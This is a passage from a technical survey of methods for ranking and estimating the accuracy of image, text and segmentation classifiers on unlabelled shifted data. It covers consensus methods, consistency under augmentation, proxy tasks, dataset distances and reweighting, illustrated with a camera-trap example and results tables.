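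Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) is a 2025 refinement of the original method. When some target inputs look just like source inputs, the original method trains the critic to agree with the candidate on the source inputs and disagree with it on their near-copies in the target data. ODD finds this overlap with a classifier that distinguishes source from target inputs, and trains the critic to disagree only outside it. This gave closer estimates of target error while keeping the bound reliable.

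Valid upper bounds on error can still rank models incorrectly. If model A has a true error of 20% and a bound of 35%, and model B has a true error of 25% and a bound of 30%, ranking by the bound selects B, which is 5 points less accurate. That may suit a group that mainly wants to avoid a very bad model, since B is guaranteed at least 70% accuracy and A only 65%. The gap between the bound and the true error can easily differ between candidates because each critic uses a different network's features.

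### A foundation model as the reference

FRAP, a method from Li and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, either CLIP or SigLIP, as the reference. The reference's raw scores are nearly equal for all classes, so FRAP first divides them by a temperature chosen to bring the reference's probabilities as close as possible to the candidate's on the target images. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Each image's score is the sum over classes of the candidate's probability times the averaged probability. FRAP sets a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and estimates the error as the share of target images whose scores do not exceed it.

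| Method | Average error over 18 targets, in points |
|---|---|
| CLIP's predictions used directly as labels | 10.32 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| FRAP with a random reference | 8.10 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed temperature | 5.65 |

FRAP with CLIP narrowly beats COTT, the thresholded transport method from the previous section. But FRAP slightly beats ATC even when its reference outputs random probabilities, so much of its accuracy must come from the candidate's own outputs and the source threshold. Replacing the random reference with CLIP reduces the error by only about 1.6 points. CLIP is a poor reference for some tasks, such as handwritten digits, where FRAP was off by 12.42 points and mean confidence by 1.97.

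Li and colleagues report estimation error but no ranking. FRAP has a weakness as a ranking method because the candidate's own predictions are part of the reference. A more confident candidate gets more weight in the average and so agrees more closely with it. The source threshold corrects for this only if the candidate is about as overconfident on the target as on the source. Comparing all candidates with the same reference, without mixing in their own predictions, would avoid the problem but would depend entirely on how well CLIP recognises the species.

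### Ranking by consensus

LaF, a method by Hu and colleagues, instead builds the reference from the whole pool, using only the models' predicted classes. It drops the inputs on which all models agree and takes the majority answer on each remaining input as a provisional label. It scores each model by how often it matches these labels, and each input by how many models disagree with them. It then treats the true labels as unknown and repeatedly adjusts both sets of scores to make the observed predictions as probable as possible. Usually reliable models therefore count for more than usually wrong ones. The final model scores give the ranking.

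Hu and colleagues tested LaF on 165 networks and nine benchmark datasets of images, text and program code. These are its rank correlations on the three natural shifts:

| Dataset | Original test data | Shifted data | Range of accuracies on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.39 | 0.91 | 65.30–76.82% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.80 | 0.71 | 71.35–72.35% |
| Java250 (program code) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 57.24–81.67% |

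LaF did better on the shifted iWildCam photos than on the original ones, probably because the models' accuracies were 11.52 points apart on the shifted photos and only 1.54 points apart on the originals. On the Amazon reviews, even choosing the worst model would lower accuracy by just one point.

LaF did not always rank the best model first, even when its correlation was high. On the original test data, it did so for three of seven datasets, but not for Java250, where its correlation was 0.96. In the paper's comparisons, LaF usually did better than methods that label up to 180 inputs. The paper does not include source accuracy as a baseline, so it cannot show whether the models' consensus adds any information beyond source accuracy.

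*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) does make that comparison. Its method, CODA, chooses a few inputs to label, but its starting estimate uses no labels. For each input, CODA sums the models' probabilities for each class and takes the class with the highest total as the consensus label. It then counts how often each candidate predicts each class on inputs with a given consensus label, such as fox. It combines these counts with a default assumption of 50% accuracy to compute the probability that each candidate is the best.

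On 20 of 26 tasks, this starting estimate matched or beat the best earlier method for choosing without target labels. Twelve of the tasks use DomainNet, with 200 candidates each. Averaging the regrets that Kay and colleagues list for those twelve gives the following:

| Method | Average regret, in points |
|---|---|
| Source accuracy, reweighted towards target-like inputs | 17.48 |
| Nuclear norm | 4.86 |
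| Entropy | 4.39 |
| Source accuracy | 2.35 |
| Agreement with the pool's ensemble (EnsV) | 2.00 |
| CODA without labels | 1.07 |

CODA had a lower regret than source accuracy on eight of the twelve tasks. The two scores based on a single model's outputs did worse than source accuracy, whereas the nuclear norm had strong results in the previous section. The pool of candidate models may partly explain this. The candidates come from ten training methods that adapt a model to unlabelled target images, and some of those methods directly optimise such scores.

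On iWildCam, the regret was 9.8 points for source accuracy, 6.1 for CODA and 0.9 for EnsV, so CODA's more elaborate use of the consensus is not always better. The comparison there is also unfair to source accuracy, because Kay and colleagues included only WILDS datasets on which choosing by the supplied validation data gave a regret of more than one point.

Consensus methods, like the three-model calculation, wrongly count near-copies of a model as separate evidence. The DomainNet pools contain 20 checkpoints from each training run, and a group with a similar pool could limit the problem by keeping only a few checkpoints from each run.

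Unbalanced classes can also lead CODA to choose a poor model, even after it receives some labels. On CoLA, a two-class task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it overestimated how balanced the classes were. Its regret was 0.4 points after 50 labels, but by 100 labels it had switched to a model that predicted the same class for every sentence, which raised its regret to 56 points.

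## Consistency under augmentation and self-supervised tasks

The conservation group can also test a candidate without other models by altering each new photo, for instance by flipping or darkening it, and checking whether the candidate still gives the same answer. A darkened photo of a fox still shows a fox, so if the answer changes, the group knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even though nobody has labelled the photo.

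### Two consistency scores

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, make several randomly altered copies of each target input. They run the model on the original and its copies, and record the share of predictions that go to the most frequently predicted class. The model's neighbourhood invariance is the average of these shares over all inputs.

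Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, also use confidence. Their effective invariance compares an original with one altered copy. If the model's confidence is p on the original and p′ on the copy, the score for that input is

√(p × p′) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 if it is not.

Here are both scores for one candidate on five photos, with its confidence where effective invariance needs it.

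| Photo | Original | Flipped | Cropped | Darkened | Neighbourhood invariance | Effective invariance (original and darkened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox, 0.96 | fox | fox | fox, 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | fox, 0.90 | fox | coyote | fox, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | coyote, 0.60 | coyote | coyote | coyote, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 4 | fox, 0.65 | coyote | coyote | coyote, 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
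| 5 | fox, 0.55 | coyote | fox | coyote, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | | | | | 0.80 | 0.46 |

On photo 3, the candidate always gives the same answer but with low confidence, so only its effective invariance is low. Neither average estimates accuracy. With two classes, for example, neighbourhood invariance cannot fall below 0.5, even when accuracy does.

Changing a model's temperature affects its effective invariance but not its neighbourhood invariance. Label smoothing can therefore put a candidate at a disadvantage on effective invariance, as it does on mean confidence.

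In 2022 tests on shifted ImageNet data, Deng and colleagues found that effective invariance tracked accuracy more closely than unchanged answers or mean confidence alone. They also tried Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between the two full sets of probabilities. Its linear correlation with accuracy was −0.861 on the source test set, but only between −0.297 and 0.131 on three shifted sets. On hard images the probabilities are often nearly even, so the divergence is small even when the two outputs favour different classes.

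### What a changed answer proves

If altering a photo never changes its true label, a model that gives different answers for the original and the altered copy must be wrong on at least one of them. A model that does this on 30% of photos therefore has an error rate of at least 15%, averaged over originals and copies. Consistent answers don't show that a model is accurate, because it can give the same wrong answer both times.

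In a two-class task, let c be the share of photos on which the answer stays the same, and let s be the share of those on which it is right. Where the answer changes, exactly one of the two versions is right, so

average accuracy = (1 − c)/2 + cs = ½ + c(s − ½).

Ranking by consistency orders the candidates correctly by this average if they all have the same s and it is above one half. Suppose A has c = 0.90 and s = 0.80, and B has c = 0.95 and s = 0.70. B is more consistent, but its average accuracy is 69%, compared with 77% for A. The group can measure c but needs labels to measure s.

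### How well consistency ranked classifiers

*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the neighbourhood-invariance paper, evaluated 3,222 models. The table gives Kendall's correlation with target accuracy among models trained on the same data, averaged over pairs of training and target datasets. In the inference task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

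| Task and models | Richer alterations | Simple alterations | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.750 | 0.202 | 0.542 |
| Review ratings, convolutional networks | 0.677 | 0.544 | 0.507 |
| Review ratings, RoBERTa | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.698 |
| Inference, convolutional networks | 0.570 | 0.452 | 0.433 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.570 |

For images, the simple alterations are flips and crops, and the richer ones come from RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts. For text, the simple method replaces random words, and the richer one, SSMBA, corrupts part of a sentence and has a language model reconstruct it.

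The choice of alteration mattered most for images, where flips and crops ranked models much worse than ATC did. Strength also mattered in a test on toy reviews, where the correlation rose and then fell as SSMBA corrupted more of each sentence. One altered copy per input worked nearly as well as 100.

Ranking the models in these pools may be easier than choosing between models in practice. To get a wide range of accuracies, the researchers trained some of the text models on partly random labels, including models in both RoBERTa pools. Random labels probably lower both accuracy and consistency, which would raise the correlation between them. The advantage over ATC also disappeared for review ratings when the pool mixed architectures, with correlations of 0.588 for SSMBA and 0.671 for ATC. The comparison doesn't include source accuracy as a baseline.

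For effective invariance, the main test used 150 ImageNet models and two alterations, rotation by quarter turns and removal of colour. These are the rank correlations in the published version of *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*:

| Test images | Rotation | Removal of colour |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (source) | 0.927 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected) | 0.943 | 0.876 |
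| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.897 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.846 | 0.900 |

Removing colour worked better than rotation only on ImageNet-R, where colours often differ from those in photographs. On ImageNet-A the two correlations were lower, at 0.703 and 0.778. It is unclear how much effective invariance adds to source accuracy. In another pool of ImageNet models, source accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.954 on ImageNet-V2, slightly above both figures here. Yu and colleagues included neighbourhood invariance in ODP-Bench, where most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

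### Ranking segmentation models

Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, for example as part of a cell nucleus or as background. In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) rank these models by how little their predictions change when the input or the network is disturbed. Each model segments an image once normally and once with either added noise or dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal features.

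One version of the score is the share of pixels that get the same label in both predictions. It counts only pixels that at least one prediction assigns to the structure of interest, because otherwise the large background would dominate. A second version applies effective invariance to the same pixels. A third, for separating individual objects, checks whether pairs of pixels that belong to the same object in the first prediction also belong to the same object in the second.

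The table gives rank correlations with performance (F1), each averaged over four target datasets.

| Score | Mitochondria (15 models) | Nuclei (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged labels, noise | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Unchanged labels, dropout | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Effective invariance, noise | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Effective invariance, dropout | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Transfer Score | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.20 | 0.17 |

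Transfer Score is an earlier method for choosing among models adapted to unlabelled target data. The nuclear norm, which did well on classification, was almost useless here. On three-dimensional jaw scans with 42 structures, consistency ranked eight models with correlations between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the version. For separating individual cells or nuclei, correlations averaged between 0.83 and 0.85 across five to eight models.

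The results are good on real changes of microscope, species and hospital, although most of the pools are small and the main comparison omits source accuracy. Talks and colleagues note that models with similar performance on their own source data differed widely on the target, so source accuracy might have been a weak baseline. They also never saw a model with low consistency and high performance, which fits the argument above that unstable answers prove error, although stable answers can also be wrong.

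### Stable answers that are wrong

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. The earlier candidate that labels every photo "coyote" with 95% confidence has a neighbourhood invariance of 1 and an effective invariance of 0.95, far above the scores of the candidate in the five-photo example. Talks and colleagues saw this failure among their weakest models, some of which marked a whole image as foreground or background. They suggest also checking how much predictions differ between models. In classification, a class-spread score could detect the same collapse.

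Training on the tested alteration can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Suppose a two-class candidate has c = 0.80 and s = 0.80, which gives an average accuracy of 74%. After further training on darkened photos, c rises to 0.96. If s falls to 0.75, average accuracy is still 74%, but the candidate now ranks above others it previously tied with. In the extreme case of a network designed to ignore rotation, a rotation test gives no information about accuracy.

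The evidence is mixed on whether consistency can still rank models when some were trained with augmentation. The ResNet-50 networks that Deng and colleagues tested for effective invariance in 2022 included 14 trained with heavy augmentation. These 14 followed the general trend between invariance and accuracy on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNet-A, while three networks trained on more real images followed it on both. In the segmentation study, however, consistency still ranked the models in pools that mixed training with and without augmentation.

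Training for consistency on the target itself caused a clearer problem. Talks and colleagues adapted 12 mitochondria models with Mean Teacher, which trains a model to give stable predictions on unlabelled target images. On the VNC target, the rank correlation was only 0.24, compared with 0.47 after an adaptation method without consistency training. Some of the models had learned to consistently mark the wrong structures. On the other three targets, the correlation after Mean Teacher was between 0.81 and 0.91.

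Many alterations leave a background shortcut intact. The classifier that tells hares from rabbits by the ground gives the same answer when a photo is flipped or slightly cropped, because the ground is still in view. At a site where the shortcut usually misleads, those stable answers are mostly wrong. When s is below one half, a higher c means lower accuracy under the formula above, so the ranking is reversed. Replacing the ground in each photo would expose the shortcut, but the group would first have to suspect it.

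Text is hard to alter without changing its label. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review should change the predicted rating, so a consistency score would penalise a model for correctly changing its prediction. Smaller alterations can also affect the label. "A poodle is running" implies "a dog is running", but not "a puppy is running".

Ranking models by consistency is harder on specialised text. When Ng and colleagues tested their inference models on clinical notes, Kendall's correlation for convolutional networks was between 0.08 and 0.25, depending on the alteration. For RoBERTa, it was between 0.46 and 0.54 with three more careful methods, but 0.01 with random word replacement. Ng and colleagues advise checking the score on labelled test data when suitable alterations are hard to define, but this requires target labels.

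### Tasks whose answers the user already knows

The group can also test each candidate on a second task for which it can generate the correct answers itself. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise both the object in an image and how far the image had been rotated. The two tasks share the network's internal features but have separate final layers, or heads. At the new site, the group would rotate each photo by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Because it knows which rotation it applied, it can measure rotation accuracy without labelling any animals.

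The original experiments tested one network at a time on hundreds of altered test sets. The linear correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy was 0.977 for CIFAR-10 and 0.883 for objects cropped from COCO, a collection of everyday photos. A line fitted to the altered sets gave accuracy estimates of 91.89% on CIFAR-10.1 (the true value was 88.15%) and 53.10% on the USPS handwritten digits (the true value was 65.52%).

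The two accuracies move together if the shift damages features that both tasks rely on to a similar extent. When this condition fails, rotation accuracy can be misleadingly high or low. Many camera traps print the date along the bottom of each photo, so a rotation head could score nearly 100% by finding the date while the features for recognising species get worse. A ball looks much the same when rotated, so rotation accuracy can be low on photos that the classifier gets right.

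Comparing different models adds another problem. For model i, a linear relationship has the form

classification accuracy = u_i + v_i × rotation accuracy.

For one model, u and v can stay fixed from one test set to another. Between models they can vary with the architecture, the weight given to the rotation task and how well each head trained. Deng and colleagues list both accuracies for five networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

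| Network | Classification accuracy | Rotation accuracy | Linear correlation across altered test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.51% | 92.07% | 0.987 |
| VGG11 | 92.53% | 91.32% | 0.990 |
| ResNet26 | 92.84% | 87.84% | 0.975 |
| ResNet44 | 93.73% | 88.81% | 0.981 |
| DenseNet-40 | 94.75% | 91.28% | 0.981 |

For each of the five networks, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy have a correlation of at least 0.975 across test sets. Between networks, however, their rank correlation on unshifted data is −0.6. Selecting by rotation accuracy would pick VGG19, the least accurate classifier of the five, with a regret of 2.24 points. Rotation accuracy can therefore rank models backwards, but five networks on unshifted data are not enough evidence that it usually does.

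The quality of the estimates also depends on the network. In *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data*, Chen, Zhang and Song estimated accuracy on 40 shifted versions of CIFAR-10. The rotation method had a root mean squared error of 7.13 points for one network and 13.39 for another, while mean confidence had errors of 6.99 and 8.72, respectively.

Downloaded candidates will rarely have a rotation head. The group could freeze each candidate's features and train the same kind of head on top, which would make the comparison fairer. Reed and colleagues did something similar in 2021 for features learned without labels. According to *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025), they found that rotation accuracy was strongly related to accuracy on later classification tasks, but the method needed extra training time. Training a second task together with the classifier can also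 affect the classifier. Solving jigsaw puzzles lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about two points, though rotation prediction did not lower it.

*CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses a contrastive task instead. The network must match an altered copy of an image to the original among the other images in the batch. The user made the copy, so knows the right match. Peng and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem that bounds classification loss above and below by contrastive loss, with a margin that shrinks as the number of competing images grows. The theorem assumes that the model minimises the contrastive loss, which a model trained on the source may not do on the target.

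Peng and colleagues tested one network per dataset on 400 altered test sets. Contrastive accuracy had a rank correlation with classification accuracy of 0.957 for CIFAR-10 and 0.962 for COCO, compared with 0.981 and 0.881 for rotation accuracy. Each correlation is again for one model across test sets. Choosing between models by contrastive accuracy would at least require using the same batches for every candidate, because a match is easier to find among ten photos than among a thousand.

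## Distance between datasets and regression on past shifts

Consistency scores rely on altered copies of the new, unlabeled photos. The conservation group can also alter its old, labeled photos and measure how a candidate's accuracy falls as the photos become less like the training data. If accuracy falls steadily with distance from the training data, the distance to the new site's photos should predict accuracy there.

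### Three ways to measure distance

Researchers usually compare two sets of photos by a network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each photo just before its final layer. The Fréchet distance uses the features' means, μ, and covariance matrices, Σ, on source and target:

‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_sΣ_t)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old photos, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on the new ones, the distance is 3² + 2² = 13.

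Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar photos are within each set with how similar they are between sets. For a similarity function k, its square is

E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)],

where s and s′ are random source photos and t and t′ random target photos. If k simply multiplies the two photos' features, the result is the squared difference between the means, or 9 in the example. Other choices of k also detect differences in spread and shape.

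Ben-David and colleagues proposed a divergence based on a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier's error on held-out inputs is ε, the divergence is 2(1 − 2ε). This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, 1.6 if it is wrong on 10% of inputs, and 2 if it is always right.

### From distance to accuracy

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, use a meta-regression, which treats each dataset as one data point. For one of the group's candidates it would work like this:

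1. Set aside labelled old photos that the candidate has not trained on.
2. Make many altered copies of the whole set. Each copy gets new backgrounds, cropped from a random picture, and three of six alterations such as rotation or a change of brightness.
3. Measure the candidate's accuracy on each copy, using the original labels.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance from the training set to each copy, in the candidate's own features.
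5. Fit a line that predicts accuracy from distance.
6. Compute the distance to the unlabelled new photos and read the estimated accuracy off the line.

A second version replaces the line with a small neural network, which also uses the mean and a compressed covariance of each copy's features.

Deng and Zheng tested one digit classifier trained on MNIST and one object classifier trained on COCO. For both classifiers, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91 across the altered copies. The table compares estimated and true accuracy on real datasets, in per cent. The last row shows the share of inputs with confidence above 0.7.

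| | SVHN (digits) | USPS (digits) | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Line | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Confidence above 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |

The neural network was the most reliable overall, although the simple confidence threshold did better on the three object datasets. The line failed badly on Caltech, giving it the lowest estimate of those three datasets when it was the easiest for the object classifier. Caltech's pictures show prominent objects against plain backgrounds, which makes them easier to classify than COCO's cluttered scenes but also very different from them, and the distance measures only that difference.

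### Why the regression fails on a new kind of shift

Guillory and colleagues compared these distances with the difference of confidences, fitting every regression on synthetic corruptions of ImageNet. On other synthetic corruptions, the Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences both had an average error of 3.9 points, against 7.6 for mean confidence. On natural shifts, the difference of confidences still beat mean confidence, which needs no regression, but none of the distances did. MMD came closest, with an error of about 10 points against 9.2 for mean confidence, while the classifier-based distance was hardly better than assuming no drop in accuracy.

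A distance combines every change in the features into one number, but only some of those changes reduce accuracy. Suppose a candidate loses 2 points of accuracy for each unit of distance in the features it relies on, and nothing for changes in the others. If the features it relies on account for half the distance in every altered copy, the fitted slope is a loss of 1 point per unit, and the regression predicts a loss of 20 points for a new site 20 units away. The true loss is 8 points if those features account for a fifth of the distance there, and 32 if they account for four-fifths. Two candidates that rely on different features could therefore get the same estimate even though their true losses differ by 24 points.

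More altered copies of the same kind would not help, because the regression would learn the same ratio from all of them. A more varied set might help. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regressions on natural shifts instead, the error of the difference of confidences on ImageNet-A fell by almost 10 points, to 29.3. The distances improved too, but they still did worse than mean confidence.

Some harmful shifts produce no distance. Suppose half the old photos show hares on snow and half show rabbits on grass, while at the new site half show hares on grass and half show rabbits on snow. A candidate whose features record only the ground has a distance of zero, because both sites are half snow and half grass, but its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A candidate whose features record only the animal's shape also has a distance of zero, but its accuracy stays at 100%.

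### Why a distance alone cannot rank candidates

A distance measured in one fixed set of features, such as those of a public ImageNet network, is the same for every candidate, so it cannot rank them. Adding source accuracy to it gives the same ranking as source accuracy alone. Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound on target error that is the sum of a classifier's source error, a divergence between source and target, and the error of the best single classifier for both. For candidates built on the same features, only the first term differs, so the bound also ranks them by source accuracy.

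Measuring the distance in each candidate's own features gives different scores, but the scores are not on a common scale. Doubling a network's features and halving its final layer's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the Fréchet distance in the earlier example from 13 to 52. The distance also depends on the number of features. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its final layer and ResNet-50 has 2,048, so if all of them were independent and shifted equally, ResNet-50's distance would be four times as large.

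The classifier-based distance avoids the problem of scale, but a network that records more detail can make the two sites easier to tell apart without being less accurate. Conversely, a network that computes the same features for every photo has a distance of zero by all three measures but cannot recognise anything.

Fitting a separate regression for each candidate converts its distance into an estimated accuracy. Suppose candidate A's fitted line is 90 − 0.5 × distance and its distance to the new site is 40, while B's line is 86 − 3 × distance and its distance is 4. The estimates are only four points apart, 70% for A and 74% for B, although B's distance is a tenth of A's. Doubling the values of A's features would quadruple its distances and divide its fitted slope by four, leaving its estimate unchanged.

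At short distances these estimates mostly follow source accuracy, because each candidate's estimate is close to its regression's intercept. At long distances the ranking depends on the slopes, and an error in one candidate's slope can easily rank it above a better candidate. Deng and Zheng tested only one classifier per task, so their results do not show whether fitting a separate regression for each candidate picks the better model.

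### Reweighting the labelled source data

Importance-weighted validation ranks candidates on the labelled old photos, but counts a photo more if it resembles the new ones. Each photo's weight is

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

Under covariate shift, a candidate's weighted accuracy on the old photos equals its target accuracy on average, as long as the old photos cover everything that appears at the new site. The classifier that tells old photos from new ones can also supply the weights. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives a photo probability g of being new, that photo's weight is g/(1 − g).

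Suppose 90% of the old photos were taken by day and 10% at night, but only 20% of the new ones were taken by day. Day photos then get a weight of 0.22 and night photos a weight of 8.

| | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Source accuracy | Reweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 59.0% |
| Candidate B | 88% | 75% | 86.7% | 77.6% |

Source accuracy ranks A higher, but reweighting correctly ranks B higher. If only 1% of the old photos were taken at night, though, each night photo would need a weight of 80. Among 1,000 labelled photos, ten would carry 80% of the total weight, and each one a candidate got wrong would lower its estimated accuracy by 8 points. With no night photos, reweighting could not estimate accuracy at night.

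In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) address this problem for models adapted to unlabelled target data. They point out that ordinary importance-weighted validation is unstable because its variance has no upper limit. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation, computes the weights from each model's own features, where source and target usually overlap more than in the raw images. The weights should average 1, so the method also corrects the estimated loss when a sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted photos, which pushes the average above 1.

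Using a model's own features brings back an earlier problem. In the hare example, a candidate that records only the ground has the same features at both sites, so all its weights are 1 and its estimated accuracy is still 100%. Photos on which two candidates agree would also cancel from the comparison if the candidates shared one set of weights, but they don't when each candidate has its own.

Reweighting can do much worse than leaving the source data unweighted, as it did in the DomainNet comparison by Kay and colleagues. DomainNet's styles, such as sketches and photographs, probably overlap too little for reliable weights. In *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue that a selection method should above all avoid picking the worst model in the pool. Reweighting is hard to recommend by that standard because it can fail so badly.

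More recent work makes the estimate steadier or relaxes its assumptions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) considers source data in which past decisions determined who got a label, as when doctors choose which patients to test. If patients of a given kind had a one in four chance of being tested, the estimator multiplies the shift weight of each tested patient of that kind by four. It also predicts a model's loss from the inputs, averages those predictions over the target, and uses the weighted source data only to correct them. When the predictions are good, the corrections are small, so large weights should distort the estimate less. On intensive-care records, the estimator tracked the true target loss better than methods that handled only the shift or only the missing labels.

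Chen and colleagues built a method called SEES on their looser condition. It reweights the source data to make its inputs match the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and a few features. On natural shifts, SEES reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. Both methods are meant to estimate the performance of a given model, not to rank several.

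### Projection Norm

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measures distance between networks instead of datasets. Its method applies to a candidate fine-tuned from a pretrained network. It labels the target inputs with the candidate's predictions and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained network on them. It then fine-tunes another copy on the same number of labelled source inputs. The score is the Euclidean distance between the two copies' weights, and a larger distance predicts a higher error.

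For three networks on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Projection Norm had an average R-squared of 0.972 with error, against 0.939 for ATC. For two language models on shifted tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.603 and 0.522. On CIFAR-100, the prediction errors of mean confidence and ATC had a correlation of 0.98, but Projection Norm's were almost uncorrelated with those of either method. Projection Norm needs enough target inputs for fine-tuning. Its R-squared on CIFAR-100 was 0.942 with 1,000 inputs and 0.466 with 100.

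Each of these correlations was computed for one network across many test sets, so they do not show that Projection Norm can rank a pool of models. Comparing candidates fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would at least be fair in one respect, because they all share the same copy trained on source data. The score then depends on a candidate only through the classes it predicts, so label smoothing or temperature cannot raise it without changing those classes. Across architectures, the distances are measured in different weight spaces and have no common scale. Yu and colleagues excluded methods that need extra training from ODP-Bench, so its comparison of ten scores does not include Projection Norm.

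### Ranking models on a stand-in dataset

A distance that is the same for every candidate can still help the group choose a dataset on which to compare them. If another labelled dataset resembles the new site's photos, the group can rank the candidates by their accuracy on it.

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, tested this on person re-identification, the task of finding pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. They ranked 280 models, ten training checkpoints from each of 28 methods. To build a stand-in dataset, they started with a pool of 8,144 people from ten labelled collections, leaving out the source and target each time. They divided the pool into 20 clusters and measured each cluster's distance from the target, using the Fréchet distance and the difference in feature variance. They then drew 500 people, favouring the closer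 clusters. They computed all the distances with one public ImageNet network.

The table gives rank correlations with performance on the target. UnrealPerson is a collection of computer-generated people.

| Source → target | Source validation | Random sample of the collections | UnrealPerson | Searched stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 → DukeMTMC | 0.320 | 0.725 | 0.837 | 0.858 |
| MSMT17 → Market-1501 | 0.335 | 0.643 | 0.854 | 0.884 |
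| Market-1501 → DukeMTMC | −0.119 | 0.713 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| Market-1501 → MSMT17 | −0.173 | 0.711 | 0.941 | 0.949 |
| DukeMTMC → Market-1501 | 0.314 | 0.642 | 0.837 | 0.866 |

Even a random sample from other collections ranked the models far better than the source did. Sun and colleagues suggest that many of the models had overfitted their fairly small source datasets, in which case almost any outside data would help. The search raised the correlation by only 0.006 to 0.030 over using UnrealPerson alone, although a user would not have known beforehand that UnrealPerson was such a good choice. Replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD lowered the correlation by less than 0.01.

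The choice of model also improved. In the first row of the table, performance is mean average precision, which is higher when the right pictures come near the top of the search results. The best model scored 38.12 on the target, and the model chosen with the searched stand-in scored 38.10. The model chosen with the random sample scored 36.05, and the one chosen by source validation scored about 5.5 points below the best.

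Re-identification suits this approach because the stand-in can show entirely different people. A classifier needs a stand-in with the same classes, so the conservation group would have to find labelled photos of the same species. When Sun and colleagues ranked 70 classifiers trained on DomainNet's clip art, the searched stand-in was the best option for four of five target styles and second best for the fifth, but it did not clearly beat the best single style. Each search could draw on only four other styles, which differed greatly from one another.

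The search also matches collections only by how their images look. A collection from another forest could match the new site's light and vegetation but show hares on snow, as the source photos do. Ranking the candidates on that collection would then favour the same ones as ranking them on the source photos, whatever the hares at the new site are standing on.

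## Invariance penalties and differences between training domains

The conservation group's old photos come from several camera sites, which researchers call training domains. The group can pool the photos to measure source accuracy, or it can compare how each candidate behaves across sites. A candidate that behaves the same way at every old site may be more likely to do so at the new one. The group can make this comparison before the new camera has taken any pictures, as long as it knows which site each labelled photo came from.

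Researchers developed most of these measures as penalties to add to the training loss, a use covered in a later section. Here the candidate models are already trained, and the group would use the penalties only to rank them.

### Three penalties

Write R_e for a candidate's average loss at site e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best at every site. Its practical version multiplies the model's raw outputs, f, by a single number w, and measures how fast the loss at each site changes as w moves away from 1:

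IRM penalty = Σ_e ‖∇_w R_e(w · f)‖², at w = 1.

V-REx, from Krueger and colleagues (2020), is simpler. Its penalty is the variance of the losses R_e across the sites.

CORAL, from Sun and Saenko (2016), compares features instead of losses. For two sites with feature covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ and d features, the penalty is

‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

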